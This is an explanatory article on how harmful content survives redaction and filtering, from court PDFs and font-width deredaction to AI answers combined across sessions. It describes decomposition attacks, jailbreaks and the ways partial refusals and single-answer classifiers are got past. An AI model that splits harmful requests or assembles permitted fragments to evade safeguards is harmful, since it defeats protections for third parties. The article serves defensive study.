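# Residual harm in partly redacted AI outputs, and harm assembled from separate permitted answers

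## Redaction and filtering, and what each one checks

Redaction removes or covers chosen parts of a text before other people see it. Courts redact the names of witnesses, and ministries redact files before they release them. More recently, researchers have redacted the answers of language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a user's request. Filtering, by contrast, leaves the text whole and either passes or blocks it. A company that runs a language model can check every request and answer and block those that break its rules.

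Redaction is based on the assumption that the danger in a text lies in particular words, which an editor can find and remove, and filtering, in its simplest form, on the assumption that it lies in particular answers, which a checker can recognise one at a time. These assumptions hold often enough to make both safeguards useful. Where they fail, an adversary (here, anyone who wants the withheld material for a harmful purpose) may still learn a good deal from text that has passed inspection.

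### Deleting parts of a text

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *redaction* in its glossary as the removal of information from a document or dataset for legal or security purposes. InterPARES, an archival research project, defines it as the masking of confidential or offensive information, and notes that a masked word may keep a few letters from which the reader can infer the rest. Whether removing or masking words also removes the information depends on what else is on the page and what the reader already knows.

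Span-level redaction deletes only the stretches of text, or spans, judged unsafe and releases everything else. A span can be as short as one token (a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models process text) or as long as several sentences. In *HiddenGuard*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) built such a system for model answers. They objected that models trained to refuse can only answer or refuse, so a model may withhold basic public information about a medicine because somebody could misuse it. Deleting only the harmful tokens would let honest users see the rest of the answer. Mei and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring tokens one by one misses the wider context, and harm often depends on how words combine.

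### Passing or blocking each answer

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, expressed the assumption behind filtering as a function. The model provider fixes a set P of permissible texts. Given a text x, the filter f returns x if x is in P, and otherwise returns another text from P, such as a refusal. Whether a text is permissible therefore doesn't depend on who reads it or what they have read before.

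The rules that define P can concern form or meaning. A rule about form, which Glukhov and colleagues call syntactic, might ban every word on a list, and a computer can check it with certainty. A rule about meaning, or semantic rule, might ban instructions for illegal acts. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can enforce semantic rules reliably in all cases. Their argument for computer programs rests on Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour falls within a given non-trivial class. For other texts, they point out that an innocent-looking string may be a forbidden text in code, and that a filter has no way to detect which readers hold the key. They concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The argument about codes assumes a model that can carry out any encoding a user describes.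 Both results concern the worst case and don't establish how well a filter handles ordinary traffic.

In practice the checker is usually another model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes guard models, which take a written policy and a text and return "safe" or "unsafe". Developers commonly report these models' accuracy on single prompts and single responses. A response-level filter is a check that judges one request or answer without regard to the others.

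A filter's performance depends measurably on how much it can take into account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had protected some of them with one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this arrangement with answers that looked harmless without the question. Anthropic's researchers then tried a single classifier that assesses the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old system over 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one over 226,000, a little under half the rate. Two is a small number to base a rate on, and the two systems protected different models. Still, the direction is what one would expect, and a leading developer has in effect acknowledged that a filter can misjudge an answer it sees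 alone. The new classifier covers only one conversation, so it can't take into account what the same person asked in earlier ones.

Any filter also stops some people who meant no harm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags, and it limits how strict a safeguard can be. Pramod and colleagues therefore compare monitors by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed false positive rate, which they cap at 10 percent. That cap suits an experiment in which a flag leads to a closer look, but a commercial service that refuses flagged requests outright needs a far lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05 percent of live traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. That is 500 flagged exchanges per million instead of 3,800, and most of the people flagged were presumably asking about something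 legitimate.

### A surprise party

A surprise party shows how both safeguards can work as designed and still give away a secret. Maya's colleagues are planning one for her birthday, and one of them writes to the others: "Saturday at seven, back room of the Italian place. Bring a card for Maya, and not a word to her about the party." The message is about to go to a list that includes Maya, so a colleague deletes the word "party". Maya still guesses the missing word, because the message tells people to bring her a card on Saturday and keep something from her. Deleting the mention of the card, the warning and Maya's name too would eventually stop her from guessing, but perhaps well before that, the guests would no longer know what to bring.

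Now suppose nobody sends a message, and the office has an AI assistant with orders never to tell Maya about a party. On Monday she asks which evening most of her team has blocked out, and the assistant says Saturday. On Tuesday she asks whether the back room of the Italian place is free that evening, and the assistant says no. On Wednesday she asks whether the office has ordered a cake for the weekend, and the assistant says yes. A response-level filter checks each answer for any mention of a party and finds none. Each answer is an ordinary fact about the office, but Maya puts the three together and works out that there is a party.

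That last step, recombination, means putting separate answers together into something that none of them contained. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls whoever does this the composer, which may be a person or a second language model. The paper uses the term "compositional safety risk" for the danger that individually allowed answers become unsafe only once a composer has joined them. Because recombination takes place outside the system, a filter on the first model cannot check it.

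A stateful monitor, which keeps a record of earlier requests and judges new ones together with them, might have caught Maya. It would have reviewed Wednesday's question about the cake alongside the questions about the evening and the room. But it would also have caught the colleague who asked the same three things to book a farewell dinner. A longer record will contain more harmless sets of requests that resemble a harmful one, so the false positive rate matters even more here than it does for single answers.

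The assistant could also have given a partial refusal, which withholds some of what the user asked for and supplies the rest. Asked about the cake, it might have replied that it could not discuss the occasion but that the bakery would deliver on Saturday at six. A partial refusal resembles a redaction that the model performs on its own answer, and it carries the same risk. Liao and colleagues regard it as a critical weakness against questioners like Maya, because a model can detect the danger in a request and still supply fragments that are useful to the composer.

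### Three questions about what remains

Discussions of redaction and filtering often run together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Did the safeguard actually remove the text it flagged?
2. Can a reader still infer the content of that text?
3. Does what remains help anyone to do harm?

Anyone with the file can determine whether redacted text was removed from it. The check is worth doing because a black bar drawn over a word in a digital document may leave the word in place underneath.

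Residual information is what a reader can still work out about the deleted content from the released text, so it depends on the reader as well as the file. Maya can infer a lot because she knows when her birthday is, while a stranger who found the same message could infer less. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) test what readers can still infer in *RedacBench*. They break a text into propositions, the smallest units of information that a reader can infer from it, including those that the text never states. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a certain company, one proposition is that the writer works with that company. After the redaction, they count a proposition as "removed" only if a reader can no longer infer it, which is a stricter standard than deleting a word. They adopted it because methods that match keywords often leave the sensitive meaning in place or cut so much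 that the text is no longer useful.

Residual harm is the help that a redacted text still gives towards a harmful goal. It can be absent even when there is a lot of residual information. The stranger may guess that there will be a party but have no way to spoil it. Residual harm can also remain when the reader infers nothing about the deleted words. If the colleague deletes everything except "Saturday at seven, back room of the Italian place", Maya may have no idea what the event is, but still go there out of curiosity, walk in on the preparations and ruin the surprise. A test of inference alone would pass that redaction. This distinction matters for dangerous technical material because an adversary seldom needs to restore the original text and may need only one missing piece of a plan.

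### Jailbreaks and decomposition attacks

Maya could have tried a more direct method, a jailbreak, by posing as the organiser or using clever wording until the assistant told her about the party. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's guide to the field's terminology, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs. It succeeds when the model produces an answer that it should have withheld.

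Maya used her three questions for a decomposition attack, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combining the answers. Pramod and colleagues define it as a set of requests that together are enough to achieve the harmful goal, when no single request is. None of the answers has to be forbidden, so a model that resisted every known jailbreak could still be vulnerable.

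*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) traces the difference to what each adversary wants. A "security adversary" tries to force a particular forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to know something, and succeeds by degrees as the permitted answers shift their beliefs towards the truth. The usual measure of an attack is the share of attempts in which the model returns a forbidden answer. Maya's three questions would score zero on this measure, so the secret would appear safe.

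In everyday use the distinction is less clear. A real series of questions may include one or two that would worry an attentive reviewer, and some attacks combine splitting with disguise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, but that users sometimes still get them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. These two methods call for different remedies, because better recognition of forbidden answers helps against rephrasing but not against requests that are each innocent on their own.

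### What the adversary could get anyway

If Maya's brother let the secret slip a week ago, the assistant's answers about the room and the cake did no damage, however neatly they fit together. Any claim about harm therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of what the adversary could have done without the text. Misuse uplift is how much more often an adversary succeeds with a model's help than with the means already available. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that web searches and freely downloadable models without safeguards are enough to solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. An attack that extracts such readily available answers from a guarded model reveals a gap in its safeguards but shows very little about danger, and a filter that blocks them scores well on the tests without protecting anyone.

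The argument from the baseline has limits. Facts that are easy to find one at a time may be hard to find together, and Jeon and colleagues note that language models can now assemble scattered posts and emails that were once too laborious to analyse. The relevant comparison is therefore with the effort an adversary would need to find, select and join the pieces. The baseline also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so help that counts as uplift today may soon be widely available. They use "marginal risk" to mean the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

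The cases start with court files, where the flagged text sometimes stayed in the document. Next are intelligence secrets, the bird flu papers of 2011, and two experiments with automatic redaction. The remaining cases concern permitted answers. They cover how researchers measure what these answers reveal and how much they help, what partial refusals and separate sessions add, which incidents companies and the press have reported, and whether monitors with memory can do better.

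## Court files whose blacked-out text could be recovered

An editor redacting a court file can overlook a word that should be removed. The software can also cover a word without removing it. Even when a word has been removed, a reader may work it out from the rest of the page. News reports tend to call all of these botched redactions, but they have different remedies. More careful reading would catch an overlooked name but wouldn't fix a faulty tool, and a tool that does remove the text may still leave enough clues for a reader to guess it.

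### Text left under the box

In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a response to prosecutors who had accused him of lying to them. Black boxes covered several passages, but reporters soon recovered the text and learned of an allegation that Manafort had shared campaign polling data with an associate whom the FBI linked to Russian intelligence. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) traces the failure to a program with no true redaction function. Somebody had used it to draw boxes over the text, which left every character in the file.

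Electronic court filings are usually PDFs, which store text and shapes separately, so drawing a black box over words doesn't delete them. The mistake is easy to miss because the page looks the same whether or not the text has been removed. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched about ten million documents in RECAP, a public archive of US federal court records, and found 710 with readable text under the boxes, or roughly one in 14,000. Those 710 documents exposed 6,541 names, and many had whole paragraphs under the boxes.

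In November 2025 Congress gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The department released a first batch of 4,085 PDFs on 19 December, and within days people on social media were showing how to read blacked-out passages. The Washington Times (2025) described one such passage, from a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate. The department said the faulty redactions dated from the original court filings.

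The technical evidence supports the department on this point. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a random sample of the new files for the PDF Association, an industry body, and found no recoverable text. He traced the reports of recoverable text that he checked to exhibits from older lawsuits, which the department had published earlier with text still under the boxes. But his sample was small, and he did not analyse later batches. According to PBS, Associated Press reporters found some recoverable text beneath the redactions in a much larger release on 30 January 2026.

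Wyatt also found more harmless leftovers, such as a hidden record of the software that had processed the files. Such clues can mislead, as his reading of the file numbers shows. The numbers ran up to 9,664 with many gaps, but they count pages, and by his own tally the release had 9,659 pages. Nearly all the gaps are therefore the later pages of longer documents. Wyatt instead concluded from them that the department was still withholding at least 5,879 documents.

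### Names that nobody covered

The January release also left the names and faces of sexual abuse victims visible, along with bank account and Social Security numbers, according to *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in*, an Associated Press story in the South China Morning Post. Reviewers had not marked these details for redaction, so no tool could have protected them.

Inconsistent redaction of duplicate documents exposed more text. The Associated Press found names that reviewers had deleted from one copy of a document and left in another. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) describes a Justice Department presentation that appears six times in the release, with different information blocked out each time. Anyone who compares the six versions can read everything except what is hidden in all of them. Copies of a document can be combined in the same way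 as a chatbot's separate answers, and a reviewer who checks one copy at a time cannot notice the problem.

Newsday reports that the department blamed technical or human error and took down many of the problem files to redact them again. Hundreds of lawyers had left their regular work to get through millions of pages before the deadline. The error rate is unclear. PBS quotes Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as putting the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials", while OPB gives the department's figure as 0.1 percent of pages. Per million pages, those rates would mean 10 and 1,000 pages with errors, respectively. The larger number fits better with the department's statement that it was fixing thousands of documents. Blanche may have misread the fraction .001, which equals 0.1 percent, as a percentage.

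### The index of the Maxwell deposition

Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate, testified under oath in a civil lawsuit in 2016. In October 2020, a federal court in New York released the transcript with many of the names blacked out. Like many such transcripts, it ended with an alphabetical index of the words spoken and the pages they appeared on. The names were blacked out there too, but their entries kept their alphabetical positions and page numbers, which journalists at Slate used to identify several of the people.

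An alphabetical index can help a reader recover a blacked-out word, even if the editors have removed that word everywhere it occurs, because the neighbouring entries show where it falls in the alphabet. For example, a blacked-out entry between "cake" and "candle" must begin with "ca". If the index also places the entry on a page about planning an office party, a reader may soon guess "calendar".

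### What the width of a gap gives away

In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so the width of a word depends on its letters. Even in a document with no index, if the redaction leaves everything else in place, the gap is exactly as wide as the missing word, and a reader can rule out any word that would not fit.

Suppose an office newsletter announces the winner of a baking contest, but the editor removes the name before printing. Eight people entered, and each was equally likely to win: Ann, Bob, Eva, Ivy, Jim, Max, Rob and William. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Eight possibilities make three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In Times New Roman a capital B is as wide as a capital R, so "Bob" and "Rob" fill the same space, and none of the other six names does. If the gap has that width, only those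 two candidates remain, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The width therefore reveals two of the three bits, even though every letter of the name is gone. A reader who also knows that Bob was on holiday can work out that Rob won.

Bland and colleagues average this leak over all the names that the page might be hiding, and call the result mutual information. If X is the hidden name and Y is the page after redaction, the average leak is

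I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the name beforehand and H(X | Y) is what remains, on average, once the reader has seen the page. In the baking contest, one bit remains if Bob or Rob won. Each of the other six names has a width of its own, so if one of those six won, the gap gives the name away and nothing remains. H(X | Y) is therefore 2/8 × 1 = 0.25, and the average leak is 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits.

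Researchers had already used the width of a gap, together with the sense of the sentence, to identify a hidden word in a US intelligence brief of 2001. Bland and colleagues found a finer clue in the exact positions of the remaining letters. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts some letters sideways to correct small mismatches between its own layout and the font's. The shifts are too small to see; at a common type size the file records positions in steps of 1/6,000 of an inch. Word carries the mismatch along the line from left to right, so the shift of a letter after a hidden name can depend on the name itself. If someone then deletes the name from the finished PDF, the remaining letters keep their shifts, which can still reveal something about the name.

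### Eleven redaction tools

The researchers tested the redaction tools an ordinary user might find, taking the 11 that appeared in the first five pages of web search results, and all of them left some clue to the hidden text. Two left the full text under the box, as in the Manafort filing, and their developers have since repaired them. Four removed the text but preserved both the width of the gap and the tiny shifts around it. Two kept the exact or nearly exact width but not the original shifts. The other three, including Adobe's in its normal setting, turned the page into an image, from which a reader can still measure the gap approximately. Adobe denied that its tool works this way, but the researchers' tests indicated that it does.

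They then measured how much a gap reveals. They inserted each of 151,671 American surnames into text from the *New York Times*, removed it, and recorded which surnames left identical traces. The uncertainty would be 17.2 bits if all the surnames were equally likely, but it is 13.1 bits because some are far more common than others. The table gives the results for 10-point type, including the chance that a reader who guesses the most common matching surname is right.

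| Font and software | Bits leaked, of 13.1 | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

Calibri, which had been the default font in Microsoft Office since 2007, leaks the most because its letters vary more in width. In Courier, where every letter is equally wide, the gap reveals only the number of letters, and the leak falls to 2.7 bits. Adding a first name makes guessing harder, but a reader would still be right up to 38 percent of the time. There are so few countries that the best guess at a blacked-out country name was correct in 92 to 99 percent of cases in fonts other than Courier.

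### Real documents

These were simulations, and real files pass through many hands and programs, so Bland and colleagues examined four collections of real documents: government records released under the Freedom of Information Act, reports by inspectors general, papers from the Digital National Security Archive, and court filings that mention redaction. The collections held about 60,000 redactions where the software had removed the text. The researchers attacked only hidden names that came first on their line in files with Word's exact pattern of shifts. That left 711 redactions in the freedom of information records, 58 in the inspectors' reports, 9 in the security archive and none in the court filings.

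For 422 of these 778 redactions, their program found no candidate that fitted. For eight it found exactly one, and five of those eight were nationalities in the security archive, where the list of candidates had only 509 entries. For the remaining 348 it returned a list of possibilities. In the freedom of information records, the median list had 494 names, down from about seven million. The researchers say in the abstract that they "effectively deredact hundreds" of real redactions, which is fair only if narrowing the list of candidates counts. Elsewhere they describe their method more carefully, as ruling names out. They also estimate that in about 17 percent of cases the program returned a list without the right name.

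The researchers tested the method on names they already knew because the text had been readable under boxes in court files. They removed the names properly and ran the program. Whenever a name was in their dictionary, the program's list of possible names included it. In the two cases where the name was the only hidden text on its line, the lists had 24 and 210 entries, and the right name was not the most common on either.

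A list of 494 surnames is of little use to a stranger, but a gang that suspects one of a dozen members of talking to the police starts with only 12 candidates, and the width of the blacked-out gap may be enough to identify the informant. The researchers calculate that a typical Word document leaks about 13 bits of information about a surname, enough to single out one person among about 8,000 equally likely ones. Their experiments used national lists of names, so they probably understate the danger from people who know the case.

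Redacted numbers and long phrases are safer than redacted names. In a sample of 100 redactions, the researchers found 52 personal names, 26 phrases too long to attack and 17 numbers. Numbers leak very little, since most fonts give all digits the same width.

### Repairs

Bland, Iyer and Levchenko released free software that finds text left under boxes and deletes it. The software can also round off or remove the tiny shifts, pad the gaps to standard widths and convert the page to a font with letters of equal width. They estimate that less than five bits of information leak after the font is changed. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), they say that they are not releasing their models of how Word positions letters, which is the part of the work that would help an attacker most.

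Turning pages into images is a common precaution, but it protects only partially. In a test with ten names from court documents, it cut the leak from about 11 bits to about 8, and the authors warn that their test may have missed some of what an image reveals. The safest method, which the US National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the name in the original document with a meaningless word before making the PDF, so that the gap has the width of the replacement rather than the name.

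Courts can't always change a record's fonts or spacing, because doing so weakens the claim that it is the real document with some words missing. The researchers reported the leak to Microsoft and Adobe. Both acknowledged it, but as far as the researchers knew, neither had made changes that would help much by the time of publication.

### AI in government redaction

By 2026 people were asking whether AI had decided what to redact in the Epstein files. Katie Phang, a lawyer and journalist, sued Blanche that April, arguing among other things that the Justice Department had redacted documents improperly. The Dispute Index's *Phang v. Blanche* (2026) follows the case, in which Judge Emmet Sullivan granted her a preliminary injunction in June. In November the department stated in a sworn declaration that it had used Everlaw software to review the files. Raw Story's *DOJ's 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein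 redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) notes that Everlaw offers generative AI tools, but it was unclear whether the reviewers had used them.

Phang (2026) went further and wrote that Blanche had admitted using AI software "to redact & withhold documents". The declaration, as Raw Story describes it, does not establish that, because using software with AI features doesn't necessarily mean using those features to redact or withhold documents. The filings also include instructions for applying redactions in batches, but software without AI can do that too.

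Other evidence about the review suggests that people did the redacting. Rye (2026), in *The Justice Department Wrote Down How to Make the Epstein Files Disappear*, quotes a departmental memo of 4 January 2026 instructing lawyers to choose one of five tags for each document and to apply redactions themselves. According to AlterNet's *FOIA analysis reveals 'chaotic' and 'frenzied' Epstein files review process*, staff learned to redact with Adobe's software during an earlier stage of the work, and because nobody had given them a list of names to protect, they deleted every name except Epstein's and Maxwell's. These accounts are second-hand, and written instructions don't prove what reviewers did. Sullivan ordered the department to produce its administrative record by 1 December, and that record could show how reviewers decided what to black out.

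There is firmer evidence that the government intends to use AI for this work in future. In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) reported in September on plans to use it for freedom of information requests, and warned that agencies might end up withholding even more. The most obvious benefit would be fewer missed deletions, since a program can compare six copies of a presentation more consistently than a tired lawyer can. But a program could find every name in a file and still leave gaps exactly as wide as the deleted names, because the software that writes the PDF determines the width of the gaps.

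## Intelligence secrets inferred from context or compiled from unclassified facts

Readers can rarely identify a blacked-out word from the width of the gap without also using the rest of the sentence and their knowledge of the world. Intelligence agencies have long worried about readers who can do this. They also worry that a foreign service might work out a secret by combining several harmless facts that nobody blacked out. American courts have largely accepted this risk as a reason to withhold harmless facts, while critics complain that it could justify withholding almost anything.

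### A missing word in the President's Daily Brief

On 10 April 2004 President George W. Bush released part of the Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, that the CIA had given him on 6 August 2001, five weeks before the attacks of 11 September. According to Saylor Academy's *Memo Example*, no sitting president had released any part of a Daily Brief before. The released section was a page and a half long. According to one sentence in it, a member of the militant group Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an [blank] service" about Osama bin Laden's plans for a strike in the United States. The blank presumably hid which country's intelligence service had received the report.

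David Naccache, a cryptographer at the smart-card maker Gemplus, saw the page on television over Easter. He gave the puzzle to Claire Whelan, a graduate student at Dublin City University whom he was helping to supervise, and she solved it in under a week. *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* (Markoff, 2004) describes the method. One program first straightened the copied page, which was tilted by about half a degree. The researchers then identified the font as Arial and measured the blank in pixels, the dots that make up a scanned image. A computer calculated the width of each dictionary word in Arial and rejected any that differed from the blank by more than three pixels.

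Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, a report for the journal *Nature*, gives the number of candidates at each stage:

| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Dictionary words of the right width | 1,530 |
| Words that also made grammatical sense | 346 |
| Words left after a person had read the list | 7 |

The seven were "Egyptian", "Ugandan", "Ukrainian", "uninvited", "unofficial", "indebted" and "incursive". By these figures, the grammar program removed 77 percent of the candidates it received, and a person reading quickly removed 98 percent of the rest. Markoff instead says software made the whole cut from 1,530 to 7. If Butler's account is right, the result depends heavily on one person's judgment of what an intelligence report might contain, and nobody measured how often that judgment is wrong.

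Naccache told Butler that "Egyptian" seemed the most likely word. Markoff reports that the researchers had "high confidence" in it and ruled out Ukraine and Uganda because those countries were less likely to have such information. The grammar also supports "Egyptian", because the word before the blank is "an" and careful writers put "a" before "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan". The program seems to have checked for an initial vowel without considering how the word sounds. With those two excluded, "Egyptian" is the only nationality left, though "unofficial" still fits the sentence. Neither journalist reports that the government confirmed the word, so "Egyptian" remains a very good guess.

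The researchers also applied the method to a Defense Department memo about Iraq's military use of civilian helicopters, and concluded that South Korea was probably the supplier of know-how whose name had been blacked out. They presented both results at an informal session of Eurocrypt, a cryptography conference, and won the prize for best talk. Naccache conceded that more than two or three missing words in a row would produce too many candidates, and that whole missing paragraphs were "impossible to tackle".

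One intelligence expert told Butler that rumours about likely fits might do as much damage as releasing the full text. This kind of residual harm can occur even if the reader guesses wrong. If newspapers had settled on Ukraine, its government would have faced awkward questions about a report it had never received. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Markoff that agencies withhold many things improperly, and he worried that the official response might make the technique less useful for finding them. Other experts feared that agencies would use the technique as an excuse to release even less.

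### The mosaic theory in court

Whelan could see from the black mark which word was secret, but the mosaic theory concerns secrets with no such mark. It holds that facts that seem insignificant individually may become significant in combination. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument, often for keeping something secret.

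Later judges borrowed wording from *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on a former CIA officer. Marchetti had spent nearly 14 years at the agency and had signed an agreement not to disclose classified information. After resigning, he published a novel about an invented "National Intelligence Agency" and an article criticising the CIA, and he was planning a book about his experiences. The government sued to make him submit his writing for approval before publication. The court agreed, but limited the CIA's veto to classified information that was not already public and gave the agency 30 days to reply to each submission.

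Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth gave a practical reason for judges not to second-guess the agency's classifications. "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to somebody who knows the context, he wrote, and courts were poorly equipped to learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell the difference. He used this point only to settle who should decide whether a secret was worth keeping. The CIA had already classified the facts in dispute, and Marchetti remained free to publish anything unclassified. Judge James Craven agreed with the outcome but not with a flat rule against review. He would have presumed a classification reasonable and let the author try to prove otherwise.

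In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the idea. Members of the public had asked who carried out MKULTRA, a CIA research programme connected with brainwashing and interrogation. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to request government records. Of the 80 institutions where the work took place, the CIA named those that did not object. It withheld the names of the others and of the individual researchers. The Court held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom a 1947 law required the agency's director to protect.

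The institutions were not sources on this reasoning, but the Court let the CIA withhold their names too, because someone who knew the programme could often deduce from a university's involvement which of its scientists had done the work. The director could therefore withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might lead an observer to a source. The Court quoted Haynsworth's sentence in support, although he had been writing about classified facts. It added, as an example, that a foreign government could learn what interested the CIA just from knowing that the agency subscribed to an obscure but publicly available technical journal from Eastern Europe.

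*Sims* is the theory's most persuasive example because the inference from the harmless fact to the secret is short and easy to state. Only a few people at any one university would have had the right expertise. The Department of Justice had described the same inference in its brief, from an innocuous detail to a source's identity. Many later claims have been much vaguer.

### The rule on compilations

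The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs the classification of national security information. Section 1.7(e) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. A NASA regulation, *§ 1203.302*, repeats this test and defines a compilation as an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items.

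Suppose everyone in Maya's office can see everyone else's calendar, and each colleague's entry for Saturday evening reads "busy". No single entry gives away the party. But if the organiser lists everyone who is busy, and only Maya's name is missing, the list reveals a relationship that no single entry does. Under a rule like section 1.7(e), the office could restrict the list and leave the calendars open. Under the reasoning in *Sims*, it could also hide individual calendar entries.

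The compilation rule is more modest and requires more of the official, who must have a particular association in mind before classifying anything. It also protects less, because keeping the organiser's list secret doesn't stop Maya from compiling her own from the calendars.

### An article on the hydrogen bomb

By early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had prepared an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that everything in it was already in the public domain. In late February one of the editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

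The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) sets out two claims by the government. The first was that the magazine's article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. The second was that even information from public sources could become subject to classification and censorship if it was "drawn together, synthesized and collated" into a form that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it. Its editor argued that publication would show how little the country's security depended on secrecy.

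Judge Robert Warren found that some important concepts in Morland's article were not public. Other parts had appeared in scattered sources, but he thought the article was more accurate and complete than anything in print. He also considered the work of compiling it important, since Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant and to ask the right questions. On this view, a compilation can be useful to an adversary even when every piece is public, because it saves the adversary the search.

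Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. He did not believe it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that would take a large industry and many scientists. His claim about uplift is a better answer to the magazine's point about public sources than a claim of secrecy would be.

Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a "disparity of risk" and sided with the government. The weakness in this reasoning is that it compares how bad the two mistakes would be but not how likely each is. A government that could always describe a large enough catastrophe would win every such case. Warren did have sworn statements from scientists and cabinet members that the danger was real,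 but he also noted that wise and patriotic experts had reached opposite conclusions.

The judge offered, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, to appoint five mediators to try to agree on deletions. The parties didn't settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the disputed technical parts. To his knowledge, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

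The injunction lasted only months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. No appeals court decided whether the government may suppress a compilation made entirely of public facts. Warren did not need to decide that either, because he found that parts of the article were new.

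Others produced the material quickly, but that doesn't prove it had been public all along. Because of the lawsuit, everyone knew that there was something to look for, and officials suspected leaks. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a newspaper report in the CIA's archive, quotes one man with a more innocent explanation, that writers who made the same mistakes as Morland might have used the same public materials. The report also says that when the government asked to drop the case, its lawyers asked for continued protection of their confidential court filings. The government had prepared these filings to prove that the compilation was dangerous, and its lawyers said some were more sensitive than the article itself.

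### The argument for withholding a harmless fact

Put as a series of premises, the case for refusing to release a harmless fact runs roughly as follows:

1. Hostile intelligence services collect large numbers of facts and are good at combining them.
2. Some secrets can be inferred from facts that are each harmless.
3. This particular fact would bring such a service appreciably closer to a particular secret.
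4. The agency is better placed than a court to judge whether it would.
5. The damage from losing the secret would outweigh the public's interest in the fact.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and *Sims* gives a convincing example of the second. They are also the ones an agency can support with general remarks about intelligence work. They don't establish anything about a particular document without the third premise.

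Let S be the secret, f the fact that somebody has requested, and K everything the adversary already knows. The third premise then amounts to the claim that

P(S | K, f) is appreciably greater than P(S | K),

where P(S | K) is how probable the secret looks to the adversary beforehand, and P(S | K, f) is how probable it looks once the agency has released the fact. The difficulty is K. The agency seldom knows what its adversaries know, and the person requesting the document knows even less about it.

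For any fact f and any secret S, there is also some possible K that makes the fact enough to reveal the secret. K need only include the belief "if f, then S". For example, if Maya knows that her office orders lemon cake only for surprise parties, she can infer a party from the flavour of a cake. For any fact, then, an adversary might know something that would make it dangerous. An agency that argues only this has not distinguished the document it wants to withhold from any other document.

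### Pozen's objection and the government's reply

David Pozen wrote the best-known criticism of the mosaic theory while he was a student at Yale Law School. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), he accepted the theory as "essentially valid" but objected that agencies, which began using it more aggressively after the attacks of 2001, applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. He also saw a conflict with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, and argued that courts should examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

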